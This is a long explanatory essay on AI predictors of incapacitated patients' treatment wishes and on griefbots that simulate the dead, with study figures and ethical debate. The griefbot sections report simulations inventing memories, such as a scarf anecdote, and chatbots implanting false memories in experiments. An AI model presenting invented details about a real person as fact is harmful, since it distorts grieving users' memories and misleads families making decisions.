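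Peng's questions were the least familiar to the twins, and hundreds of earlier answers improved predictions only a little beyond what demographics achieved. Park's games had the highest stakes, though only ten dollars, and personal information did not improve predictions of how people played. Park's participants answered everything within a few weeks of their interviews. Two weeks is long enough to reveal careless answers and uncertainty, but short enough that few people will have changed their minds. A normalized accuracy of 92 per cent therefore describes how well a model predicts a person from recent information, and it would be a mistake to apply that figure to someone whose last informative email is eight years old.

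The averages also combine easy questions with hard ones. Suppose 95 per cent of people like the woman would give the same answer to 90 questions out of 100, and they would split evenly on the other ten. A model that always gives the most common answer will be right on about 90 of the 100, but will do no better than chance on the last ten. Her son and daughter are arguing because their question is one of those ten. A more useful figure for them would be the model's accuracy on questions where people like her disagree, or, better still, on questions where her own answer differed from that of most people like her.

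A more relevant test could use living volunteers. They would hand over their email up to 2016, for example, and a model would use it to predict serious decisions they have made since, such as whether they moved a parent into their home, left a secure job or made peace with a brother. The researchers would have to remove later messages that reveal the outcome, and compare the model's predictions with guesses based on demographics and with those of a close relative who had seen the same messages. Each volunteer will have made only a few such decisions, so the test would need hundreds of people willing to let the researchers' software read ten years of their email.

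## Advance directives, relatives and the prediction of treatment wishes

Medical researchers have run a narrower version of that test for decades. They ask competent people which treatments they would want in an imagined illness, then ask a relative of each to predict the answers. More recently, they have also tested how well software predicts them. Both relatives and software are fallbacks for when a patient has left no instructions that settle the matter.

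### Why directives often fail to settle the matter

An advance directive helps only if the person completes it, the hospital finds it, it covers the decision at hand and the doctors follow it. Many people never complete one. Funer and Hempeler cite a 2017 paper that found about one in three American adults had any kind of directive. Among older Koreans the figure is 11.1 per cent, according to *Determinants of advance-directive completion for end-of-life preparedness among older Korean adults*. *Prevalence of living wills among older adults in Germany* reports that 44.8 per cent of Germans aged 50 and over had one in 2020 and 2021, including three-quarters of women aged 75 or more. Fewer than a third of Germans between 50 and 64 had one, although strokes and car crashes can also leave people of that age unable to make decisions.

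A completed directive may still not fit the case. Suppose the woman with the brain haemorrhage had written, "No life support if there is no hope of recovery." Her son could argue that a feeding tube is ordinary care, and a doctor who gave her a 2 per cent chance of speaking again might not consider her case hopeless. She could have listed particular procedures instead, but she would probably have left something out. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, point out that the standard legal forms do not cover many of the situations that arise in dementia.

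Medical records do not always reflect patients' wishes, even when those wishes are clear. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes a multi-hospital study that compared the end-of-life care patients wanted with the orders in their notes. The two matched only 30.2 per cent of the time.

Many doctors recommend advance care planning, in which patients discuss their goals and values with health professionals and may then write a directive. Earp and colleagues cite a recent summary of the research, which found no evidence that such planning influences medical decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Funer and Hempeler accept that the record is mixed but blame low uptake, shallow discussion and bad timing, and conclude that planning needs better tools. The average results of these studies fit either view. They include directives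 that nobody could find or interpret, so they don't show that a clear, recent refusal of treatment makes no difference to the person who signed it.

When an advance directive doesn't settle a treatment decision, doctors ask the family, who may know little more about the patient's wishes. *Some surrogate decision makers are unprepared or unaware of role* reports a study of 422 surrogates, 46 per cent of whom said that the patient had never discussed end-of-life wishes with them.

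### How often relatives are right

The usual figure for how accurately relatives predict a patient's treatment wishes is about 68 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing between yes and no. It comes from a review of 16 studies, which Shalowitz and colleagues describe. One study asked patients to imagine that a major stroke had left them in a coma, unable to breathe without a machine, and that after a few months their doctor thought they were unlikely to wake. Patients said whether they would want anyone to try to revive them if their heart stopped, and each patient's surrogate separately predicted the patient's answer. Across the 16 studies, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates responded to 151 such scenarios, which produced 19,526 pairs of answers.

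In these studies, surrogates whom patients had chosen predicted their treatment wishes no more accurately than those the law assigned, and surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who hadn't. Doctors were less accurate than surrogates. However, Clayton and colleagues list two studies in which surrogates who had talked with the patient about their wishes were noticeably more accurate.

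They also describe a small experiment that points to a different cause of error. All the surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted their relative's wishes correctly, compared with a third of those who heard only a verbal description. The experiment had only 14 pairs, so the size of the effect means little. But the result suggests that a daughter can know her mother well and still predict wrongly because they are picturing different illnesses.

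All these figures come from imagined illnesses. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that relatives do worse in real cases, when they are grieving and have to absorb complicated medical facts. But a real family may also have weeks to think, and can question the doctors and compare memories, as Mrs P's daughters did.

*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) studied 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over whose partners had answered the same survey. More than 80 per cent thought they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment rather well or very well. The table compares their errors with those of someone who knew nothing about the partner and always gave the most common answer.

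| Treatment question | Most common answer | Wrong if everyone gets that answer | Partners who were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuscitation if the heart or breathing stopped, in present health | Yes, 63.3% | 36.7% | 27.3% |
| Forgoing life-prolonging measures when unlikely to regain capacity | Yes, 94.6% | 5.4% | 8.4% |
| Accepting reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms | Yes, 59.1% | 40.9% | 30.4% |

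Knowing the person helped partners predict answers to the questions that divided people. On the question where nearly everyone agreed, partners would have made fewer mistakes by ignoring what they knew about the person and predicting the majority answer. The comparison slightly overstates partners' accuracy, because the last column does not count "no idea" answers as wrong.

### Predicting from people like the patient

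If the most common answer is so often right, a hospital might predict a patient's wishes as well with a rule as by asking a relative. Shalowitz and colleagues tried this with a single rule for every patient. The rule predicted that people would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. They derived the rule from opinion surveys, including one in which 75 per cent of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

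The researchers then applied the rule to scenarios from the earlier studies. It was right 78.5 per cent of the time, and the surrogates were right 78.4 per cent of the time. The surrogates did better than their usual 68 per cent, probably because these scenarios were easier, with familiar conditions such as coma. Many of the scenarios gave no probabilities, so the researchers had to treat gloomy wording as a prediction of refusal and hopeful wording as a prediction of acceptance. Even so, the rule did as well as families without any information about individual patients.

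In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the patient preference predictor (PPP). Researchers would survey many people about the treatments they would want in various conditions, and record their age, religion, education, health, attitudes and experiences. A statistical model would relate these characteristics to the choices. When a patient lost capacity, a doctor would enter the patient's characteristics and condition, and the model would return the probability that such a person would want the treatment. Shalowitz and colleagues had earlier given the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a doctorate, severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. They argued that if 90 per cent of similar men would refuse antibiotics in that state, this is strong evidence that he would too.

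In 2018 Camillo Lamanna and Lauren Byrne suggested an "autonomy algorithm" that would also use health records and social media activity. The idea appealed partly because of research on personality. In *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) mention evidence that software can predict someone's personality traits from their Facebook "likes" better than their spouse can. But predicting how sociable someone is does not show whether they would accept a ventilator.

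Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) built the first predictor of this kind to use machine learning, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They used answers from 1,811 people in the same Swiss survey to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information that a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. They trained each model on four-fifths of the people and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until everyone had been in a test group. All three models were more accurate than the people's partners, and the best reached 70.6 per cent accuracy.

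That is modestly better than predicting yes for everyone, which would have been right about 65 per cent of the time because that share of survey respondents wanted resuscitation. Some of the lead over partners may also arise because partners could say they had no idea, while a model always gives a prediction.

Survey answers can also rest on mistaken beliefs about treatment. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that only 9.3 per cent of the Swiss respondents knew that a 70-year-old resuscitated outside hospital is "very unlikely" to survive to discharge, meaning a chance of at most 25 per cent. Those who knew this were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation, after allowing for differences in health and background. A model trained on the survey therefore learns to predict what people want when they overestimate the odds of survival.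 A good surrogate, told the real odds by a doctor, might reasonably conclude that the patient would have refused after hearing them too. That conclusion would be scored as an error if the patient had said in the survey that they wanted resuscitation.

### Predictors that learn from the patient

The personalized predictor, or P4, that Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024 would learn from the patient's own records instead of data about similar people. In their later paper they suggest it could also learn from a long interview about medical preferences. They point to the digital twins built from two-hour interviews, which scored about 85 per cent, and write that similar accuracy in predicting treatment choices would be much better than most surrogates achieve.

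The surrogates' 68 per cent and the twins' 85 per cent are not directly comparable. The first is the share of answers that were correct. The second is normalized accuracy, a measure on which giving everyone the most common answer scored 75. A fair comparison would test a P4, a relative and the most common answer on the same treatment questions.

Some researchers have tried to predict treatment wishes from a patient's choices instead of their biography. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng used a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features at once. Given some of a respondent's choices, GPT-4, now a very old model, predicted others with about 70 per cent accuracy. In a separate experiment, it was right 53 per cent of the time after five sample questions and 64 per cent after ten, and more questions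 added little. In a follow-up, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues note that such results came from data in which people had similar preferences. GPT-4 may therefore have learned what the typical respondent wanted, and they ask whether models can also predict the choices of people whose preferences differ.

The National University of Singapore reports 86.7 per cent agreement between participants and an early prototype of its own P4. The tool deliberately asks people about structured scenarios that resemble the choices it will later predict. It does not use diaries or email, so the result is almost no evidence of how well a model could predict the wishes of someone who never answered such questions from the contents of their laptop. There is some reason to expect such a model to do worse. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making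 is inadequate* concludes that a person's life story is a poor guide to their end-of-life choices.

*Patient preference predictors revisited* (*Critical Care*, October 2025) reports that no hospital has successfully put any of these predictors into practice, and attributes this more to their design than to their accuracy or ethics. Developers have tried to build an electronic copy of an advance directive, with a few broad preferences meant to apply everywhere. But intensive care doctors treating a severe brain injury need help with decisions that depend on the setting, the timing and the people around the patient. For example, a prediction that a man would want resuscitation in his present health is little help a week after a haemorrhage, when the question is whether to continue treatment for another ten days to see if he wakes.

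### Whether a correct prediction respects the patient

Suppose a predictor is right that the woman would refuse the feeding tube, and its evidence is that most educated women of seventy would. Her own reason, however, was that she had watched her father decline. Many critics think that a hospital following this prediction would treat her as she wanted without respecting her autonomy, because the decision would not rest on anything she thought. Nathaniel Sharadin made an early version of this objection in 2018, calling it the problem of "naked statistical evidence". Courts are similarly reluctant to convict a man merely because most people in his position were guilty.

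An analogy with voting gives the objection some force. If a government correctly predicted every absent citizen's vote from their postcode and counted the predictions, the result would be the same as if they had voted, but none of them would have voted. However, an election can go ahead without absent citizens' votes, whereas the hospital must either continue or stop feeding the woman, and both are decisions. If she can no longer decide, the choice is between better and worse guesses at what she would have decided.

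The P4 partly meets the objection because it uses the patient's own records. In 2024 Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who also worked on the Swiss predictor, argued that this was not enough. In their view, respecting a patient requires applying the reasoning behind her preferences, which takes long acquaintance with her and which a language model would not understand. Earp and colleagues reply with the example of a grandfather who wants no treatment in a coma if he has less than a 25 per cent chance of full recovery. His family may not understand why, but knowing his wish still helps them. They add that relatives' low accuracy in predicting patients' wishes suggests that long acquaintance seldom reveals the reasoning either.

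The grandfather's reason would matter if his situation differed from the one he described. If he chose 25 per cent because he dreaded leaving his wife with the bills, and insurance now covers them, the preference may no longer hold. It probably still holds if he chose it because he could not bear to live without his memory. His family can't tell which applies if they know only the number. People can also check a stated reason, which is why Marchegiani prefers quoting the patient's words to generating an answer from them.

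Starke and Jox also warned that even a fine-tuned model could revert to the opinions most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem, since developers can choose how strongly fine-tuning changes the model, and say only experiments can settle it. Experiments so far support Starke and Jox's concern. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested gave answers closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented.

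Another critic, Ben Schwan, asked whether a P4 should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues conceded that it should predict the one that best fits her values. A patient with a morbid fear of needles might always have refused an intravenous drug, but they think it would be wrong to withhold the drug from her for that reason once she is unconscious.

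Disregarding a fear that led someone to refuse treatment is sensible, but it undermines the usual test. Studies of surrogates and predictors count an answer as correct if it matches what the person chose. A model that predicted the refusal would therefore be marked correct, even though by this standard it recommended the wrong treatment, and a model that discounted the fear would be marked wrong. To test the newer aim, researchers would have to ask people which of their choices they stand by after reflection, and count only those. Someone would also have to decide which fears to disregard. A fear of needles is an easy case, but a fear of dependence may be close to the centre of what a person values.

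According to Funer and Hempeler, the two sides have moved closer. Earp and colleagues now accept that respecting someone's autonomy takes more than satisfying their preferences, and they treat respect as a matter of degree. Following wishes the patient expressed in advance respects her most. A P4's prediction ranks lower, alongside a relative's judgement, which seems the right comparison. BMJ's *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024) goes further and argues that these tools should be defended by their other benefits, such as honouring the patient's distinct identity and easing the strain on relatives, and not by appeal to autonomy at all.

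### Posts written for an audience

Critics also distrust the material a P4 would learn from, particularly social media. Vasiliki Rahimzadeh objects that many people post only the version of their life they want others to see. Nada Gligorov and Pierce Randall add that fear of judgement shapes what people are willing to say in public.

Earp and colleagues reply that a P4 could use interviews, questionnaires and health records instead, and that anyone who didn't want it to use their posts could say so. They cite research in which people who felt more able to express their "true self" online posted more often, and more personally, on Facebook. Software might therefore be able to tell whose posts are more revealing. They also argue that the problem arises offline too. A woman discussing her future care in front of her children may stress her faith and her family and keep quiet about her wish for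 freedom.

The suggestion about frequent posting is weak, because it relies on people's feeling that they are being themselves, and someone can post intimate things every day to impress an audience. The comparison with planning conversations is stronger, but it leaves out the speaker's purpose. A woman who tells her doctor that she wants every treatment, partly to please her son, knows that the doctor may act on what she says. She has made a decision under pressure, as people often do. When she posts that a dying actor "should keep fighting", she has no reason to think about her own care.

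### How accurate is accurate enough

In 2024, Earp and colleagues wrote that a P4 would need to be only somewhat more accurate than surrogates to be useful. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style objected that this ignores the costs of regulation, data security, training staff and building a model of each patient. Nikola Biller-Andorno and colleagues argued that if hospitals used a P4 to question relatives' judgements or settle their disputes, it should be demonstrably better than relatives.

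Earp and colleagues now concede that a substantial gain in accuracy would be the strongest case for a P4. But they argue that a P4 no more accurate than a relative could still be worth having, because it would be quick, might draw on more recent information than an absent relative has, and could help patients who have no relatives. They add that developers will build most of the technology anyway for other purposes. When another group of critics demanded certainty, they answered that neither surrogates nor patients themselves could meet that standard.

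The accuracy a predictor needs depends on how the hospital uses its predictions. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions a relative is right 68 per cent of the time and a predictor 70 per cent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree in 57 per cent of cases, either because both are right (0.68 × 0.70 = 0.476) or because both are wrong (0.32 × 0.30 = 0.096). When they agree, they are right 83 per cent of the time (0.476/0.572), which would reassure a daughter who feared she was guessing. When they disagree, which happens in the other 43 per cent of cases, the predictor is right only 52 per cent of the time.

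So a predictor of about today's accuracy could support a relative's view but could hardly overrule it, and would be useless for settling an argument. Agreement between the two probably adds less support in practice, because relatives and models both tend to predict what most people want and so will often be wrong about the same unusual patients. For a patient with no relatives, even 70 per cent accuracy may beat a doctor's guess, but the hospital should first check that the predictor is more accurate than assuming the most common answer, which is easy to look up.

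### What patients and relatives want

Refolo and colleagues describe a survey of 1,169 patients in which 78.9 per cent said they would want doctors to use a predictor of their treatment wishes if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2 per cent were opposed.

For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022), Howard, Rivlin and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. After hearing how a patient preference predictor would work, 21 supported using one if it made surrogates more accurate. One said, "Two heads are better than one, my grandma always told me." Another thought it would remind surrogates whose wishes they were supposed to follow. A woman deciding for her husband of more than 60 years felt less alone knowing that other people's answers had gone into the predictor.

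Two of the five who were unconvinced thought that surrogates should do what is medically best, whatever the patient would have chosen. Another wondered how a hospital would get accurate information about a patient with nobody close, and one worried that algorithms discriminate. Five of the 26 feared that hospitals might use predictions to deny people expensive care. More than half of the interviewees were African American, and Howard and colleagues note that African Americans report more suspicion that health systems limit their treatment. They add that a predictor could be accurate about such patients and still unjust. Some people ask for aggressive treatment because they don't trust doctors to do enough for them, and a model would be trained on the request without the reason for it.

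Of the 26 surrogates, 24 thought that they should decide whether to use a predictor, even if the patient had wanted it used. This conflicts with the wishes of most patients in earlier research, who preferred whichever method predicted their wishes most accurately over the one that was easiest on their families. A woman could therefore leave instructions for her daughter to consult a P4, and the daughter could feel entitled to ignore them. Howard and colleagues advise patients to discuss this with their surrogate in advance, and to consider choosing someone else if they can't agree.

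Relatives have good reason to want help with treatment decisions. One study that Howard and colleagues cite found symptoms of post-traumatic stress in a third of people who had decided for a relative in intensive care, and in nearly 82 per cent of those who had made end-of-life decisions. A predictor could relieve this strain, but it could also add to it. Surrogates who feel sure of the patient's wishes suffer less, even though they are often mistaken, and a prediction that contradicted them would take away that confidence. Critics of the P4 also fear that a relative who disagreed with it would have to justify herself to the doctors.

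Earp and colleagues answer that families who disagree with doctors already have to give reasons, and that nobody has to consult a P4 unless the patient wanted it. They also think that having to explain why he disagrees with the prediction might help a son notice that he is arguing from his own needs. But a son who has just been told that a computer can predict his mother's wishes better than he can may be too upset to examine his motives.

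### A draft for the person to correct

Most of these difficulties arise because the prediction is made when the patient can no longer confirm it. Ballantyne and Style, though critical of the P4, suggested using it earlier, to fill in an advance directive that the person would approve or change while still competent. Other commentators have called a similar idea a P4-assisted living will. Funer and Hempeler support this use, even though they want hospitals and developers to put directives ahead of prediction.

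Such a system could use an archive without treating it as conclusive. If software had searched Mrs P's email while she was well and found the line about the pillow, it could have shown her the message and asked whether she had meant it, whether it applied to a brain haemorrhage as well as to dementia, and whether it covered a feeding tube. Her answers would have left the court with much less to interpret. If she had then signed a directive containing them, the court would have had her decision as well as evidence of her attitude.

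A draft also reduces the effort that puts people off, since it can be easier to correct a wrong statement than to fill in an empty form about one's own death. Funer and Hempeler describe a resuscitation tool that gives users a comparison to react to, such as the share of similar people who would want resuscitation if their chance of leaving hospital alive were over 30 per cent. Stating the odds in the question also helps with the ignorance that distorted the Swiss answers. The DiAD app asks users to imagine future states of health and records what they think of each.

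The main danger is that people will accept whatever the draft contains. A 2013 study cited by Howard and colleagues found that the default options in a directive influence the goals patients set, and a completed draft provides a default for every question. Funer and Hempeler warn that AI tools may also nudge users towards particular wordings, oversimplify hard choices or invent medical facts. The model's own leanings could also affect the draft. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) found that language models used for clinical questions differ in their default values and in how much they respond when a patient states a preference. Two people with the same wishes might therefore start from different drafts because their hospitals had bought different software.

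In *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy*, Daus (2025) argues that thinking about death helps people recognize which of their preferences matter most, and that both patients and surrogates may lose this benefit if they rely on a P4 instead. Someone who approves a twelve-page directive in two minutes may not have thought much about the choices in it.

Both worries are reasons to ask the person before drafting the directive. She would answer the most important questions unaided, and only then see the model's predictions and the messages they were based on. Where her answers and the predictions differed, she could explain which was right and why, and the directive would include her explanation. The differences would also show how well the model predicts her answers to real treatment questions, while she is there to judge them. If the model got a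 third of the questions wrong, she could write that into the directive too, and tell her daughter to ignore the model's predictions.

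## Griefbots and what they show about fidelity to the dead

Hospitals do not yet use preference predictors, but many mourners already talk to simulations of the dead. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) describes Chinese companies that sell "digital immortality" to thousands of customers. These griefbots show what people will accept from a system that speaks for someone who can no longer correct it. Most users want comfort or conversation, not an answer about a feeding tube, and that affects how people build and judge griefbots.

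### Building a griefbot

Griefbots are built from whatever records the maker can get, such as messages, emails, posts, photographs, videos and voice recordings. Some companies collect material from the person before death. HereAfter's app interviews customers about their lives, and Re;memory, a service from DeepBrain AI, films and interviews them for seven hours. A mourner who starts after the death may have little more than their own phone and a few boxes of papers. Their chat log with the dead person shows how that person treated them, but the Value Faces study suggests the person may have come across quite differently to others.

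The maker then has to turn the material into replies. The futurist Ray Kurzweil made a chatbot of his father, Fred, which answers questions only with exact quotations from letters and other papers Fred left. The engineer Eugenia Kuyda instead trained a neural network on text messages from her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died in an accident, so her bot could produce sentences he never wrote.

Many people now describe the dead person to an ordinary chatbot instead of training a model. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had each talked to a simulation for at least a month. Seventeen had used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot from ByteDance. Participants entered whatever they thought would capture the person. One woman wrote out the timeline of how she and her boyfriend had met and fallen in love, and a man supplied his friend's habitual phrases. A personal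 archive may play little part in such a griefbot, because the model works mainly from what the mourner remembers and chooses to mention.

Voice and face come from separate software. A voice-cloning program learns from recordings how someone sounded, then reads out any text in a similar voice. Two of Li and Lan's participants used recordings left by the dead, which took much time and technical effort. Spitale and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, report that some Chinese firms will turn a photograph into a moving, speaking avatar for as little as 20 yuan (about three dollars), while a custom video avatar can cost thousands. None of this adds information about what the person valued, because a cloned voice can read an invented line as well as one from the person's diary.

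When the records and the description don't cover something, a language model falls back on what grandmothers or fathers in general tend to say. Mourners fill gaps too. One of Li and Lan's participants, talking to a simulation of his uncle, attributed the software's memory lapses to his uncle's old age, reasoning that "it was normal for him to forget things".

### Speaking as the person or about them

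Morris and Brubaker use the term "generative ghost" for a system that can produce new material in a dead person's character, and perhaps carry out tasks. Kurzweil's bot only quotes, so it falls outside the definition. Morris and Brubaker set out seven choices a designer must make, including who authorizes the ghost and whether different audiences get different versions. For reporting someone's values, the most important choices are whether the ghost speaks as the person and whether it continues to develop after the death.

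Morris and Brubaker call a ghost that speaks as the dead person a "reincarnation" and one that speaks about them a "representation". A reincarnation of Jenny might say "I love tulips", while a representation would say that tulips were her favourite flower. Speaking in the third person makes it easier to cite a date and a witness, as in "In 2011 she told your aunt that she dreaded nursing homes". A representation can also naturally report a gap in the record, as an archivist would, by saying "her letters don't mention it". In the first person, the same gap becomes "I'm not sure how I feel about that", which sounds as if Jenny had considered the question and was undecided.

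A ghost can also stay as the person was at death or go on changing. Morris and Brubaker give the example of a dead child, whose ghost could remain a small child or "age". A ghost might also take in news about the world and the family, or newly discovered records of the dead person. These changes affect accuracy differently. Newly found letters are more evidence about the woman who wrote them, while a view on an election held ten years after her death is a guess about how she would have changed. If the system stores that guess and builds on it, her later "opinions" will depend on earlier inventions. Morris and Brubaker accept that an evolving ghost may become substantially different from the person.

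The fixed version is safer for someone who wants a representative. It corresponds to the person's last competent view, which Earp and colleagues want a P4 to recover, whereas an evolving ghost produces a later view that the person did not live to form.

### What sixteen mourners recognized

In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) at the University of Colorado Boulder let people try both kinds of ghost. Sixteen participants aged 22 to 50 each chose a relative or friend who had died and described the person's character and way of talking. They then chatted with each ghost for about 20 minutes, in random order. One spoke as the dead person, and the other introduced itself as a kind of family archivist. A researcher passed the messages to GPT-4, checked the replies and pasted them into the chat, usually after light editing. Each reply took 60 to 90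 seconds. The participants knew that a human operator was involved.

Participants almost always found the first-person ghost more believable than the third-person archivist, though not everyone preferred it. A woman whose mother had died said that the archivist "felt less like impersonating" and that the ghost was "almost too real". But several participants began calling the archivist "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it introduced itself, while nobody made the opposite mistake. Designers therefore can't rely on the third person alone to keep users aware that they are reading a report about someone.

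Participants judged the ghosts more by whether a reply felt right than by whether it was correct. For one man, a single greeting that his stepfather would never have used ruined the conversation, even though the ghost had the stepfather's background right. "That's not him anymore," he said. A woman noticed that the ghost used several Spanish endearments, of which her grandmother would have said only "mija". GPT-4 was probably drawing on Spanish-speaking grandmothers in general. Another participant was struck by the question "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered how the ghost had come up with it, though the line would suit almost anyone who had lost somebody.

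One woman thought the archivist was more like her grandmother than the first-person ghost was, because her grandmother had also talked at her instead of with her. This strong resemblance was accidental, since the researchers had not known about the habit.

Manning and colleagues conclude that emotional fit mattered more to participants than factual accuracy. Their method may have exaggerated the difference. The ghosts relied on participants' descriptions and had none of the dead people's own records, so they had few facts to get right. Participants also asked about things they had forgotten or never known, and could not check the answers. Someone asking where their mother had put her will would presumably care more about the facts. Still, the study shows that a ghost can seem convincing without access to anything the dead person wrote.

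### Correcting the dead

Li and Lan's participants had used their simulations for one month to two years, long enough to shape them. They first chose what to put in. One woman entered her grandmother's warm memories, youthful regrets and illnesses, but left out anything that might shame the family. Some users also corrected replies that sounded wrong. "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way," another woman told her simulated father. She also said she would gradually forget his stubborn, stern side "because I don't want my father to become like that". If she corrects the bot whenever it is stern, it will become more like the father she would like to remember, which Li and Lan call idealization.

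The conversations could be comforting. One participant felt guilty because she had once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. When she called the simulation, it felt as if her grandmother was forgiving her, and she felt better even though she knew it wasn't real. Her relief doesn't depend on what her grandmother thought, so it isn't evidence of whether her grandmother would have forgiven her.

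In the most troubling exchange, the woman who had left out the family's secrets showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph. The bot replied that the day had been very windy and that her grandmother had told her to wear a scarf, but she had wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. The woman could not remember this, and told the researchers that perhaps she had forgotten it, "or did the agent invent it?" Unless she had mentioned the scarf to the bot herself, the software had no information about it, and she could no longer ask her grandmother, the only other person who might have known.

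These interviews can't show how common such episodes are. Li and Lan recruited mainly from online groups that discuss digital mourning and required at least a month of use, so people who tried a griefbot once and hated it were left out. The interviews also can't reveal the worst cases, because a user who accepted the scarf as a memory, instead of noticing that something was wrong as this woman did, would not have known to report it.

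### Mnemonic distortion

The Oxford philosopher Helena Ward calls this kind of harm "mnemonic distortion" in *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion* (*Philosophy & Technology*, November 2026). It happens when a simulation misrepresents a dead person and the error enters someone's memory, so that their idea of the person comes partly from the software. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) quotes the paper at length.

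Ward accepts that memory is already unreliable. A woman's memory of a family holiday can change when she hears her brother's version or imagines what their mother would have said. But Ward argues that simulations add a distinctive risk, because a reply that echoes a real message, one that extends a known opinion and one that is pure invention can all come in the same style and apparently from the same speaker. She calls this "boundary conflation".

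Ward compares using a griefbot to reading a biography of an author you know well. Much of the book matches what you already know, so you believe the new parts too. If some of the new parts are false and nothing marks them, your picture of the author changes without your noticing. In a griefbot, a mother's familiar phrases can make unfamiliar claims about her easier to believe. Ward adds that people overestimate how accurate language models are, tend to trust a source that responds to them more than one that doesn't, and may think less clearly when grieving.

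Some users say they want only a feeling of closeness, not information. Ward replies that they will get information anyway. Someone who asks a simulation of their father about today's news forms a belief about what he would have thought of it, whereas a photograph of him contains no new claims.

In experiments, AI-generated text has changed what people remember. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a video of a crime and then had some of them answer a chatbot's questions, five of which were misleading. The chatbot produced more than three times as many false memories as the control condition, and 1.7 times as many as a survey with misleading questions. A week later, the number of false memories had not fallen, and the chatbot group was still more confident in them than the control group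 was in theirs. Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, found a similar effect with written summaries. People watched a car hit a pedestrian and then read an AI-generated summary. Those whose summary was misleading were significantly less likely to recall the event accurately.

Neither experiment involved anyone the participants loved. Memories of a few minutes of video are probably easier to alter than a daughter's memories of a mother she knew for forty years. But the daughter has stronger reasons to want the new memory to be true, and she usually has no recording to check it against.

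Ward thinks the risk depends on the bot's design. A bot could only quote the dead person, as Kurzweil's does, or it could show the person's words in one colour and the model's in another, with a link to each original message. But reminders that they are talking to a machine spoil the effect many users want. One of Manning's participants felt uncomfortable when the archivist merely introduced itself as his grandfather's representative. A company that sells comfort therefore has a commercial reason to leave out labels that would protect its customers' memories.

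### Recognizable or right

A griefbot succeeds if mourners recognize the person in it, whereas a representative has to report the person's wishes correctly, even when they surprise the family. The two standards often give the same result because families know a great deal about the person. They conflict when the family is mistaken, which is also when an independent source would be most useful.

In Marchegiani's example, Alice told a friend, but not her family, that she doubted her church's teaching on life support. A good representative would report those doubts, though her family might protest that it sounded nothing like her. A griefbot built from her family's messages with her would repeat the church's teaching in her usual phrases, and it would seem exactly right to them.

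A bot can sound right to a relative every time and still often be wrong about what the person wanted. Suppose a daughter predicts her mother's treatment wishes correctly 68 per cent of the time, the usual figure for relatives. If she corrects a bot until it always gives the answer she expects, every answer will sound to her like her mother's, but the bot will be right only 68 per cent of the time, because it repeats her own predictions in her mother's voice.

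If another system is right 80 per cent of the time (an invented figure) and its mistakes are unrelated to hers, she will reject about 39 per cent of its answers to yes-or-no questions as unlike her mother. The system will be right in about two-thirds of those disputes, but it will fail as a griefbot even though it is more accurate.

Spitale and Germani mention giving families a veto over what an avatar says. A veto would stop the avatar from insulting people or advertising funeral plans, but families would probably also veto accurate answers that they didn't recognize.

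The standards also conflict when there is no evidence. A representative should then decline to answer, but a griefbot that kept declining would be unsatisfying to talk to. One man in the Colorado study told the archivist version of his grandfather that he wasn't sure he was on the right path, and asked what his grandfather would say. After reading the answer, he replied, "That sounds like him." All the system's information about his grandfather had come from him, so the answer combined his own idea of his grandfather with whatever GPT-4 had learned about grandfathers and advice. It may have helped him as encouragement, but it would be poor evidence in an argument over whether his grandfather would have wanted the family to sell the house.

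An answer can wrong the dead even if it is correct. Morris and Brubaker warn that a ghost might reveal that a father preferred one of his sons, or correctly infer from someone's data that they were gay when they had never come out. A representative should respect a person's wish to keep a secret, so it has to be discreet as well as accurate.

### The video of Christopher Pelkey

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage incident in Arizona in November 2021. At the sentencing hearing in May 2025, Pelkey's family played a video in which a simulation of Pelkey, with an AI-generated face and voice, addressed the court. His sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script, according to Copper Courier. The Blaze reports that her husband and a friend made the video with several AI tools, using family photographs and a YouTube video as source material.

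The avatar first said that it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI", according to WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses his killer in court*. It appeared last, after ten people had spoken in support of Pelkey.

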